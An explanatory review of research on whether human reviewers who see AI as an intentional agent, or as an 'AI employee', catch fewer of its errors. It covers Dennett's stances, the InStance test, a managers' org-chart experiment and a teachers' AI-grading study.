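# How human overseers' attributions of intent to AI affect their error catching

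## Treating a machine as an agent, and measuring whether errors are caught

Human oversight of AI often consists of one person reading a system's output and deciding whether to approve it. Some reviewers treat the output as the work of something with aims and opinions, others treat it as the product of a mechanism, and many switch between the two within a morning. Psychologists, roboticists and management researchers have begun to ask whether these views affect how many mistakes reviewers find, whom they blame for the ones they miss, and how far they trust a system's explanations.

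Suppose a claims manager at an insurance company is reviewing a letter that refuses a claim. A language model drafted it, and it will go out under her name once she approves it, but it cites the wrong clause of the policy. She may think of the model as a kind of junior colleague who read the file and had a reason for picking that clause, or as software that produces likely-looking clause numbers, some of them wrong. Which view she takes could affect her chance of catching the error.

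The manager who pictures the system as a junior colleague attributes intent to it, meaning she takes its behaviour to come from its own aims, beliefs or choices.

### Three ways to predict a machine

Researchers in this area mostly borrow their vocabulary from philosophy. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies that a person playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move, and called them stances.

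A player who takes the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would be hopeless for a whole game of chess, but it is how anyone knows that a flooded computer will not start. A player who takes the design stance predicts that the machine will do what its makers built it to do, assuming every part works. A typist can predict this way that a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, without knowing how the bell works. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which leaves the intentional stance. The player credits the computer with some information (where the pieces stand) and a goal (checkmate), works out the most rational move given both, and expects the computer to make it.

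Design-stance predictions fail when the machine breaks. Intentional-stance predictions fail then too, and also when the machine is not very good, because they assume it will do the sensible thing. Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. He was writing about prediction, not proofreading, but the assumption of good sense seems ill-suited to the claims manager, whose job is to find where the draft is not sensible. He also observed that when other people surprise us, we first suppose that they had not heard something or wanted something else, and only later doubt their rationality. A reviewer who treated a language model the same way would look at a wrong clause and wonder what the model had seen in the file that she had missed. The philosophy does not show that reviewers do this, but a stance could plausibly lead to missed errors in this way.

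A person can take the intentional stance toward a machine without believing that it has a mind. Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps to explain and predict what it does, and he thought the predictions would be the same whether one spoke of the computer's beliefs or its information store. The same person can choose a stance to suit the task, taking the intentional stance when competing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, give the example of a Donald Duck cartoon, whose viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who are after his pancakes without concluding that he exists. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) read Dennett the same way in *Anthropomorphism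 in the age of Large Language Models*, their review of how people think about chatbots. So the claims manager can say "it thinks the policy lapsed in March" without believing that the system thinks.

Attributing intent, in the strict sense, goes further than treating a machine as an agent, since it means believing that the aims are the system's own. Experiments rarely separate the two, because a participant who believes a robot wants something and one who just finds it convenient to talk that way will give the same answer on a questionnaire.

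### Seeing a system as humanlike, and presenting it that way

Anthropomorphism is broader than attributing intent. It means ascribing any human characteristic, mental or physical, to something that is not human, which includes seeing a face in a cloud or finding a robot warm. Dennett's chess player can predict the computer's moves by assuming it wants to win, without ascribing any other human trait to it.

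Sakr proposed the term "institutional anthropomorphic error" for giving an AI system a human social role, with the authority that comes with it, when the system cannot carry the role's obligations and the arrangement hides who is really accountable. In a philosophical reply, *Institutional Anthropomorphic Error*, Howdle (2026) argued that this is a mistake in presenting a system as humanlike, which is different from seeing it as humanlike. Introducing a model as "your clinical assistant" gives it a place in the clinic without attributing beliefs to it. The doctor who hears the introduction may or may not then treat the model as a thinking colleague.

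Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, make much the same separation for robots. They use "humanlikeness" for what designers build in and "anthropomorphism" for an inference that the observer makes. In their example, a robot with eyes and a face backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room, and a robot designer may reflect that a colleague added the eyes to put people at ease. They complain that studies have conflated the two ideas so often that it is hard to tell whether the design or the inference produces the reported benefits.

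In an office, the employer or the software vendor decides how the AI is presented, but the hypothesis about error catching concerns how the reviewer sees it.

### The InStance test

Asking people outright which stance they have taken toward a machine works badly. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) describes a study in which people interacted briefly with a remote-controlled chair and were then asked which of Dennett's stances they had adopted. Answering that question requires some knowledge of philosophy and reliable introspection. Other researchers inferred the stance from whether people felt deceived by a robot, or from whether children put litter into a mobile bin that bowed at them.

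Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, built a more careful instrument, the InStance test. Each of its 34 scenarios has a strip of three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and a slider with a mechanistic description at one end and a mentalistic one at the other. In one, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, either because it "is counting" (mechanistic) or because it "thinks it deserves more" (mentalistic). Respondents move the slider towards the description they find more plausible, on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanistic) to 100 (wholly mentalistic).

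The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, which leans slightly towards mechanism. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this differs significantly from zero, but that shows little, since a respondent who never touched the slider would score 50. The spread of scores is more informative. Average scores for single scenarios ranged from about 10 to about 78, although the robot was always the same. Among the 89 respondents with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below the midpoint and 27 above it. Individual answers tended to cluster towards the two ends of the scale, so people seem to have explained each scene either by mechanism or by intent.

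Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) later revised the test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. They gave the scenarios to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that were most consistent with one another. Scenes showing the robot with people averaged 50.78, and scenes showing it alone averaged 30.62. A second sample of 135 produced nearly the same gap. Scores correlated only moderately, at around 0.4, with ratings of how much agency the same robot had, which supports treating the intentional stance and anthropomorphism as related but separate. Respondents who enjoy effortful thinking also scored slightly higher, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26, although the researchers had suggested in their introduction that such people would reason their way to the mechanical account. So a mentalistic answer is not a reliable sign of a lazy respondent, and it would be rash to assume that a reviewer who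 talks about what the model "wanted" is checking less carefully.

One problem with the test is that it forces a choice between two kinds of explanation that people may well hold together, as Spatola and colleagues acknowledge. Some items also introduce other considerations. In one, the robot either lost its balance or was trying to cheat at cards, and a respondent might resist the second answer because cheating is bad. When 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the draft sentences from 0 (mechanistic) to 10 (mentalistic), the supposedly mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, and Marchesi and colleagues had to rewrite 15 pairs. The test also lacks a human baseline, because descriptions such as "calibration of motors" make no sense for a person.

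People's answers depend a good deal on the form of the question. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 Swedish-speaking students pictures of "Ellis", who mops the floor, burns a cake or lies about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a woman for 47 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was, without a slider that had a mechanical explanation at one end, and the two groups gave very similar ratings. However, all of these respondents were judging pictures, and none had to decide whether to approve a draft.

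### What experimenters change

Experiments on reviewers usually change a source label, a role label or a humanlike feature and count what happens. Most do not measure whether the reviewers treat the machine as an agent.

A source label tells the reviewer whether an AI or a person did the work. Schellen and Wykowska take the belief that one is dealing with a human to imply the intentional stance, and they cite studies of economic games in which players cooperated less readily with a partner they believed was a computer. But the label changes other beliefs too. A player who thinks their partner is human also thinks that somebody will gain or lose money. A reviewer who reads "drafted by AI" may expect more errors, fewer errors, or different kinds of errors, and may stop worrying about hurting the drafter's feelings. Any of these could change how she checks the work, even if she never thinks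 about intent.

Role labels describe the AI's place in the work, such as tool, teammate or employee. In one experiment, managers reviewed documents from an "AI employee". Howdle's point applies here because a job title is a way of presenting the AI. The title may lead the manager to picture a mind, or it may only suggest that the employee has a supervisor who has already read the document.

Humanlike features include a name, a voice, a face and the use of "I". Phillips and de Visser note that researchers have called robots that look very different from each other "humanlike", which makes results hard to combine. A feature can also please or annoy people directly, without their inferring anything about the machine's aims.

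A few studies come closer by directly prompting people to see an AI's behavior as intended or designed. *Intentional or Designed?* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explained a generative AI service's failures to users in terms of either intentions or design, but measured electrical activity in the brain rather than whether anyone spotted a mistake. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) also used brain responses, to test whether people take an AI's ironic remark as intentional. The ideal experiment would vary the attribution of intent, check that participants' attributions had changed, hold their beliefs about the AI's accuracy constant, and count the errors they caught.

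### Counting the catches

To measure how many errors an overseer catches, experimenters need to know how many there are, so they plant them. These planted mistakes are called seeded errors. Suppose the claims manager receives a batch of letters with 10 seeded errors. She flags 8 passages, and 5 of them contain real errors.

Her recall, the share of the errors present that she finds, is 5/10, or 0.50. Her precision, the share of her flags that mark real errors, is 5/8, or 0.625. Researchers often combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1:

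F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.625 × 0.50) / 1.125 ≈ 0.56

A reviewer's recall can drop because they have become worse at telling errors from correct work, or because they want more evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a screen, measures the first as sensitivity and the second as criterion. Both are calculated from the hit rate H (the same thing as recall) and the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct passages that the reviewer wrongly flags. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

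A reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and a criterion of 0. A second reviewer with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.046 has a d′ of 0 − (−1.68), also about 1.68, and a criterion of 0.84. The second reviewer can tell good passages from bad equally well, but requires more evidence before reporting an error and so misses far more of them.

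F1 alone does not show which reviewer is doing better. If the batch contains 10 errors and 90 correct passages, she catches 8 errors and raises 18 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.44. He catches 5 errors and raises about 4 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.53. He scores higher, but an insurer worried about wrongful refusals would still prefer her because she misses only 2 errors, while he misses 5.

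The distinction also affects the remedy. Training or more time might help a reviewer who cannot see the errors, but a reviewer who notices an odd clause and lets it pass needs a reason to flag it. Many review tasks have no natural way to count correct passages. Studies of these tasks can report recall, precision and F1 but not d′, so a fall in catches could mean either that reviewers noticed fewer errors or that they flagged fewer of the errors they noticed.

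### Why attributed intent might matter, or might not

Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Either can occur without the other. The manager might look up every clause and still approve a wrong reading because she finds it persuasive, which is overreliance without complacency. She could also be complacent and approve a whole batch with little checking, but miss no errors because the batch happens to contain none. Researchers can't detect this complacency by counting missed errors, so they need a record of the checking itself, such as how long she spent or whether she opened the policy.

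One prediction is that reviewers check less when they see the machine as an agent. They may defer to it, as they would to a colleague who knows the file, or they may feel that it shares responsibility for the letter and put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing when it happens in human groups. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a policy commentary, likewise argues that humanlike framing and design can increase reliance and over-trust.

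The opposite prediction has some laboratory support. Schellen and Wykowska review studies in which the brain's early sensory response to a social stimulus was stronger when people believed that an intentional agent controlled it. People pay attention when someone seems to be there. They may also become suspicious, since an agent can cut corners or mislead. However, watching a robot's gaze is very different from reading an insurance letter, and people who pay attention to the drafter may not pay attention to the clause numbers.

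Attributed intent may instead make no difference, because reviewers respond only to how reliable they think the system is. If so, a manager who knows that one letter in twenty cites the wrong clause would check the letters just as carefully whether a person or a machine wrote them. Any effect of labels would come from changing how accurate people expect the letters to be. An experimenter could test this by telling every reviewer the same error rate and seeing whether the label's effect disappears.

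These accounts should produce different patterns in the data. Deference should raise the criterion without changing sensitivity, whereas loafing should lower sensitivity because the reviewer reads less of the text. Suspicion and closer attention should both increase catches, but only suspicion should also increase false alarms. Reviewers in the same experiment could also differ in how they respond. The InStance respondents split into a mechanistic majority and a sizeable mentalistic minority. If some reviewers defer to an agent while others become wary of it, an experiment could find no average difference in errors caught even though the attribution changed how nearly everyone worked.

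## Managers reviewing documents from an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. An executive at a logistics company told interviewers that the firm's agent was "technically an equivalent peer on your team" and had performance targets like everyone else. If giving an AI a job title changes how carefully managers read its work, the effect should appear at companies like this one.

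*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which managers reviewed identical documents with seeded errors but were told different things about who had drafted them. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On average, what managers were told made no detectable difference to how many errors they caught. It did seem to matter for managers whose firms already list AI agents on their org charts, and the much-quoted figure of 16% fewer errors caught comes from this group.

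The March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues contains the prompts and detailed tables, but they marked it as preliminary and have since revised and retitled it. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports the same 16% for the July version. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post that shares the paper's title, gives 17% for the newest version.

### How common AI employees are

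The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, recruited through a professional expert network. All worked in the private sector and regularly reviewed job descriptions, budgets or similar documents. Among the respondents, 31% said that their leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation chart or workflow chart. People who join expert networks may not be typical managers, so the figures are evidence only that these practices exist on some scale.

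Managers who reported that their firms list AI agents on the org chart were more likely than other managers to work for companies with more than 10,000 employees (31% versus 17%). They were also more junior on average and used AI somewhat more often.

### The task and the three descriptions

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. Wiles and colleagues dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. Managers in HR reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budget documents. They could highlight passages, flag errors and write comments.

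The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three introductions. In the finance version, the first group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the budgets. The second group read that the drafts came from "ALEX-3, your AI employee", a direct report who had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read nearly the same description of a human employee called Alex.

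The main measure of review quality was F1. The researchers also measured escalation by asking managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too. When no reward tickets were at stake, about 98% of the AI-tool group said yes. That answer was of little use, so the researchers asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had.

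Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else. The split measures perceived accountability, which may differ from how an employer or a court would assign it.

### No difference on average

Managers who believed an AI tool had drafted the documents scored an average F1 of 0.48 and caught 41% of the errors. The other two introductions changed this by less than one percentage point. The standard errors imply that the AI-employee label changed average F1 by no more than about 0.04 in either direction, so a large general effect is unlikely.

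The other main outcomes did not change significantly either. Requests for additional review, which had tickets at stake, rose by 2 percentage points from 46%. Managers assigned the AI system about 3 more points of accountability when it was introduced as an employee, a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They assigned themselves between 56 and 59 points whichever introduction they had read.

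This is the experiment's best-supported result because it uses the whole sample and the randomised comparison. For most of these managers, calling the AI an employee did not affect how well they checked its work.

### Managers with AI agents on the chart

The results were different for managers who had reported that their own firm's chart included AI agents. The table shows the average for those who read about an AI tool, and the estimated change when the drafter was ALEX-3 or Alex instead.

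| Measure, in firms with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 (AI employee) | Change with Alex (human employee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.071 | +0.053 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.077 | +0.021 |
| Requested review with tickets at stake | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability given to self | 51 | −9 | +6 |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 19 | +8 | −20 |

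F1 fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, which is the 16% decline given in the abstract. Managers at these firms also asked for more help and took less accountability when they believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts. The human-employee label did not lower their scores.

Recall and precision both fell, which hints that managers read less carefully, as social loafing would predict. If the documents contained 100 errors, a manager who thought a tool had drafted them would catch 37 and raise about 16 false alarms at these rates, while one who had read about ALEX-3 would catch about 30 and raise about 18. Mere reluctance to contradict a colleague should have led to fewer false alarms. This evidence is weak because the precision estimate is noisy and the draft contains no reading times.

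Managers' confidence in signing off did not rise detectably either, which also counts against the idea that they trusted ALEX-3 more. Wiles told Dunham that such managers do not necessarily think the work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job". She also suggested that they assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. This second explanation sounds more like trust, but the confidence ratings give it little support.

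Most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so under the ticket rules most of them were right to ask for help. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, described the rise in escalation as "passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), but the ALEX-3 label raised the share of correct escalation decisions at these firms by about 17 percentage points. Anything that made managers ask for help more often would have had this effect, so it does not show that they understood their own performance better.

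The additional requests for a second review could even make up for the missed errors. Suppose a second reviewer catches 40% of whatever the manager missed. With the tool label, the manager catches 37 errors out of 100, and half of the managers request a second review, which adds about 13 on average. With ALEX-3, the manager catches 30, and 72% request a second review, which adds about 20. The total is roughly 50 in both cases, although ALEX-3 takes up more of other people's time. The real outcome would depend on whether the second reviewer reads carefully, and Heil points out that the researchers did not observe any later review.

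### 16%, 17% or 18%

The business press mostly reports a different number. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, states that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the AI was framed as an employee.

The two figures most likely differ because they describe different measures. The 16% is a fall in F1, which also depends on false alarms, whereas "fewer errors" describes recall. Recall in the March draft fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%, and a slightly different calculation could easily give 18%. The difference matters little because the estimate is far less certain than these percentages suggest.

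A more serious problem is that BCG presents the 18% and the 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability as results for managers in general, when they come from the minority with AI agents on their org chart. Rogelberg likewise writes that those who read about an AI employee found fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also omit it from their own summary for BCG's research institute, which says that humanising AI can "reduce review quality". Dunham opens with the general claim but later explains that the label barely affected most managers. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly states both the subgroup's result and the result for most managers.

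Rogelberg also reports that the AI-employee group was more worried about being replaced and had less trust in how their company would use AI, but the March draft shows no effect of the labels on job insecurity. In the draft's survey, though, managers whose leaders talked about AI as a teammate tended to be more worried about their jobs and less trusting. The way leaders talked could have caused this, or firms whose leaders talk this way may also be the ones replacing people.

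### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain the subgroup result by how responsible managers feel for the document. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool sees it as her own work, much as she would if she had used a spreadsheet, and expects to check it before signing. If an employee drafts it, she is supervising someone else's work, and it feels natural to hold that employee responsible for the mistakes. Research on accountability suggests that people check more thoroughly when they expect others to evaluate their judgement, so a manager who feels less responsible may put less effort into checking.

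Some responsibility can pass from the manager to a human employee such as Alex, whom the firm can train, discipline or dismiss. The firm can't do any of this to ALEX-3 in a way that would matter to the AI, so the manager may feel that ALEX-3 is answerable even though the organisation can still hold only people to account. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an "accountability wedge".

Their interviews suggest that some managers already talk this way. One said that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but that the fault was still "on the technology". Krass describes another manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. When errors occur, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

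The label worked only at some firms. The researchers argue that a job title changes behaviour when the role is institutionally believable. A manager who sees AI agents on the company's organisation chart every week has reason to treat the title as real, while one whose company has never listed software there may take "ALEX-3, your AI employee" as a figure of speech or something the experimenters made up.

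This is plausible, and the accountability scores are consistent with it. But managers divided the points after they had finished reviewing, so a manager who knew she had skimmed the budgets might then have blamed the AI. To support the proposed order of events, the researchers would need to show at least that the managers who assigned themselves the least responsibility also missed the most errors. Preferably, they would also ask about responsibility before the review starts. The March draft does not report doing either.

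The wedge explains why transferring responsibility to an AI would be bad for the organisation, but not why a manager would check less. A manager who noticed that ALEX-3 could never be sanctioned would have a reason to check more, since she would be the only person left to blame. The wedge could explain reduced checking only if managers feel less responsible without thinking about who is responsible instead.

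The comparison with the human employee could help here, but the accountability question complicates it. The draft reports the AI system's share in the human-employee group as exactly zero, so comparing the AI's share with that group was bound to show a large difference. Managers in that group presumably counted Alex's share under "my team", which received about 35 points. In the ALEX-3 group, the team and the AI system together received about the same. Across the whole sample, then, managers seem to have assigned roughly as much responsibility to a human subordinate and the team as to an AI subordinate and the team.

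### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Wiles and colleagues do not give the size of the subgroup in each condition, but it must be small. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, that is about 187 managers, or about 62 per label. Only the 713 managers who submitted usable reviews have F1 scores, which leaves around 55 per label. The 16% therefore comes from comparing two groups of about 55 people.

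The draft's charts show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so more likely to exclude zero. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval for the fall in F1 from almost zero to about 0.13, or about 1% to 30% of the starting score. In a group this small, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so a significant estimate will tend to exaggerate the true effect.

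A separate test compared the label's effect at firms with AI agents on the chart with its effect at other firms. The difference was significant at the 5% level for F1 (p ≈ 0.03), and the evidence was stronger for escalation (p ≈ 0.004). The differences in accountability to oneself and to the AI system were significant only at the 10% level. Testing several outcomes will occasionally produce a false positive, and a standard correction for even five outcomes would leave the escalation result significant but not the F1 result. So the claim that managers caught fewer errors, which made the headlines, has weaker support than the claim that they asked for more help.

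It also matters whether the researchers had planned to look at this subgroup. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists error detection, escalation, sign-off confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as primary outcomes. The researchers planned to balance the groups by profession, frequency of review and use of AI at work. The registration does not mention organisation charts, or perceived accountability by name. The detailed analysis plan is not public and might mention both, but Heil writes that the split was not the primary preregistered one. The researchers also planned for about 260 managers per label, which suits a test of the average effect and is more than four times what the subgroup provides.

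The researchers asked about the charts in the first survey, before anyone had seen a label, so the labels cannot have influenced the answers used to split the managers. They also adjusted the F1 comparison for how well each manager did on a short error-checking exercise in that survey, which removes some of the chance differences between small groups.

Wiles and colleagues could not randomise which firms put AI on the organisation chart, so something else about these managers may explain the result. They checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working for a large firm produced the same pattern, and none did. But they tested each factor separately, in place of the chart question, and report no such test for seniority, even though managers with AI on the chart were more junior.

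Another possibility is that some managers simply agreed with whatever the survey put to them, and people who answer that way might also be erratic reviewers. Those who reported AI agents on the chart were more likely to say that their organisation presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%), as a teammate (51% against 24%) and as a way to accelerate careers (51% against 27%), but also that it discourages the use of AI (18% against 9%). A large company may well do all of these things in different departments. Even so, checking the charts, or asking managers to name an agent on them, would have helped to rule out this kind of answering.

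The comparison with Alex adds less than the paper suggests. It is the same regression with a different reference group and produces the same key estimates and standard errors, though Wiles and colleagues present it as a further test showing that the effect is specific to AI employees. It also assumes that the human label had the same effect at both kinds of firm. The table's separate estimate for Alex is more informative because it is in the opposite direction, but it too comes from around 55 people. Dunham's statement that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny does not hold for the full sample, where managers scored the same when reviewing Alex's work as when reviewing the AI tool's.

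The study is worth repeating with managers recruited specifically from firms that list AI agents on their org charts. Including 260 of these managers per label would reduce the uncertainty by about half.

### What changed besides the job title

The introductions differed in more than the identity of the drafter, which Wiles and colleagues describe as the only thing the experiment varied. The AI-tool group read "you used an AI tool", which makes the manager the author of the draft, while ALEX-3 drafted the documents itself. Managers had also "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A sensible person checks new software more carefully than software that has worked for six months with no mention of trouble.

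The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers at firms with AI on the chart did not check his work any less. This suggests that time on the team and separate authorship are not enough by themselves to make managers catch fewer errors. But the introduction called Alex "a recent hire", which may have led managers to check his work more closely. Of the three introductions, only ALEX-3's gave no hint of newness.

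Managers at both kinds of firm read the same introductions, so these differences cannot easily explain why only one group reacted. But they make it hard to tell whether that group reacted to the title, the name, the reporting line, the six months of service, the fact that somebody else had written the draft, or some combination of these. Introducing the tool with "your department has used this tool for six months, and it drafted these budgets" would have separated some of these possibilities.

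When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the AI-tool group and about 89% of the AI-employee group answered correctly. Wiles and colleagues kept those who answered incorrectly in the analysis, which is the safer choice, but it means the analysis includes nearly a quarter of the tool group who missed or forgot the description. If some of them thought an employee had done the work, the experiment would understate any effect of the label.

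None of the measures shows whether managers attributed intent to ALEX-3. The appendix lists questions about confidence, delegation, spending, job security, enthusiasm for AI and who had drafted the documents, but none about whether ALEX-3 had aims, understood the budget or chose its figures for a reason. The accountability points are the closest measure, but managers also gave 14 of them to the AI system when it was only a tool, and people can hold a machine responsible for a mistake without attributing intent to it, as they hold faulty brakes responsible for a crash.

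The introduction may even have discouraged managers from attributing a mind to ALEX-3. The same paragraph that made it a direct report also explained it from the design stance, as a system that "generates budget documents using natural language processing". A manager could accept this description, believe that ALEX-3 has no intentions, and still feel that checking its budgets was now partly someone else's job.

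## Teachers correcting grades labelled as AI or human

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. The researchers showed the teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark on it, told each of them that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the mark, and asked what mark the work deserved. The teachers then rated the colleague or system on five qualities, including intent, whereas the managers who read about ALEX-3 were not asked what they thought it was trying to do.

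### One exercise and one wrong mark

Each teacher saw a single exercise from their own subject, with five answers and a checklist showing which were correct. The first grader's mark was always 5 out of 10. For some teachers the checklist showed four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the first grader had been too harsh. For the others it showed one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the first grader had been too lenient. The researchers randomised the label and the direction of the error, creating four groups of about 335 teachers each.

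Their outcome, the "grading fairness gap", is the absolute distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

In the harsh case, a teacher who leaves the grade at 5 has a gap of 3. A teacher who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1, as does one who overshoots to 9.

The checklist meant that teachers didn't have to find the error, which makes this an unusual test of oversight. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reluctance to overrule a source, and that real grading is more ambiguous and often done by teachers who are tired or in a hurry.

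### What the label changed

The average gap was 1.384 points when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.584 points when it was labelled as an AI's. Even with the colleague label, teachers removed only about half of a three-point error that they could see by counting ticks. After adjusting for the teachers' counties, subjects and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.300 points (95% interval 0.104 to 0.496), or about 22%. One extra teacher in ten leaving the mark at 5 instead of correcting it to 8 would produce an effect of this size.

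The 22% estimate depends on the adjustment, as the raw averages differ by only 0.200 points, or 14%. Random assignment should make the groups roughly alike, so an estimate that grows by half after adjustment shows how much chance matters in groups of this size. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and both figures are well inside the interval.

In the lenient case, the average gap was 1.930 with the colleague label and 1.813 with the AI label. The adjusted difference of −0.108 was not significant (p = 0.685), and Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers discounted lenient marks equally whoever had given them. But the 95% interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, so the label could have widened the gap by 0.300 here as well. Their combined analysis of both cases is better evidence that direction matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and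 lenient errors. Even this evidence is uncertain, since a rough calculation from the two published intervals, treating the cases as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.15.

It is also unclear whether the teachers were deferring to the AI. A teacher who defers to a 5 should end up closer to 5 in both cases, which means a lower mark when the work merits 8 (the harsh case) and a higher one when it merits 2 (the lenient case). Teachers who saw the AI label gave lower marks in the harsh case and, if anything, slightly lower marks in the lenient case. Perhaps they marked a little more strictly when they believed an AI was involved. Extra strictness would widen the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark in the harsh case and narrow it in the lenient case, and the interval for the lenient case easily includes a narrowing of 0.3. A larger lenient group could separate the two explanations,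 because they predict opposite changes there.

Every teacher saw a first mark before grading the exercise, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from the 5 itself. Some teachers may think that four right answers out of five deserve a 7, though the results held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. For a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a plan to include teachers who see no suggested grade, and to make some of the AI's suggestions right and others wrong. The plan has no group who believe a colleague made the suggestion, so the follow-up will provide more evidence about reliance on AI than about the effect of the label.

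In their brief public registration for the original experiment, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to have 600 teachers in two groups, human grader and AI grader, and to base the outcome on how close teachers stayed to the first grader's mark. The public part of the registration does not mention harsh and lenient errors, though the private part may. The main result depends on separating the two kinds of error, because the label's estimated effect on the gap is only about 0.1 points when averaged over both.

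### Younger and more confident teachers

In the harsh case, the label had a significant effect among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

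Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a university news article, presents the younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But in the paper, Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, and urge caution about the differences between groups. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. The four results may also partly repeat one another, if the younger teachers tend to have more degrees and more confidence. The median self-rating for literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so the "low" literacy half may include many teachers who thought themselves quite capable.

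### Intent, ability and responsibility

After entering their mark, teachers rated the initial grader's ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and comprehension, each from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues use "intent" to mean benevolence, or whether the grader meant well, which is narrower than attribution of intent. A teacher might give an algorithm a low score because they think it has no aims or because they think it has bad ones, and only the second belief attributes intent to it.

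The researchers then used mediation analysis to ask whether these perceptions explained the label's effect on grading. For each perception, the method involves two estimates. One is how much the AI label changes the rating. The other is how much the gap changes with each extra point of rating, among teachers who saw the same label. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, the part of the label's effect that seems to run through that perception:

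indirect effect = (change in rating due to the label) × (change in gap per point of rating)

Suppose the AI label raised ability ratings by 0.5 points, and each extra point of rated ability was associated with a gap 0.2 points wider. The indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the label's total effect were 0.30, the remaining 0.20 would be the direct effect, which the ability ratings don't explain.

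| Perception | Indirect effect, harsh error | p | Indirect effect, lenient error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.218 | <0.001 | −0.285 | <0.001 |
| Responsibility | 0.143 | 0.016 | −0.302 | 0.003 |
| Intent | 0.057 | 0.149 | −0.288 | 0.001 |
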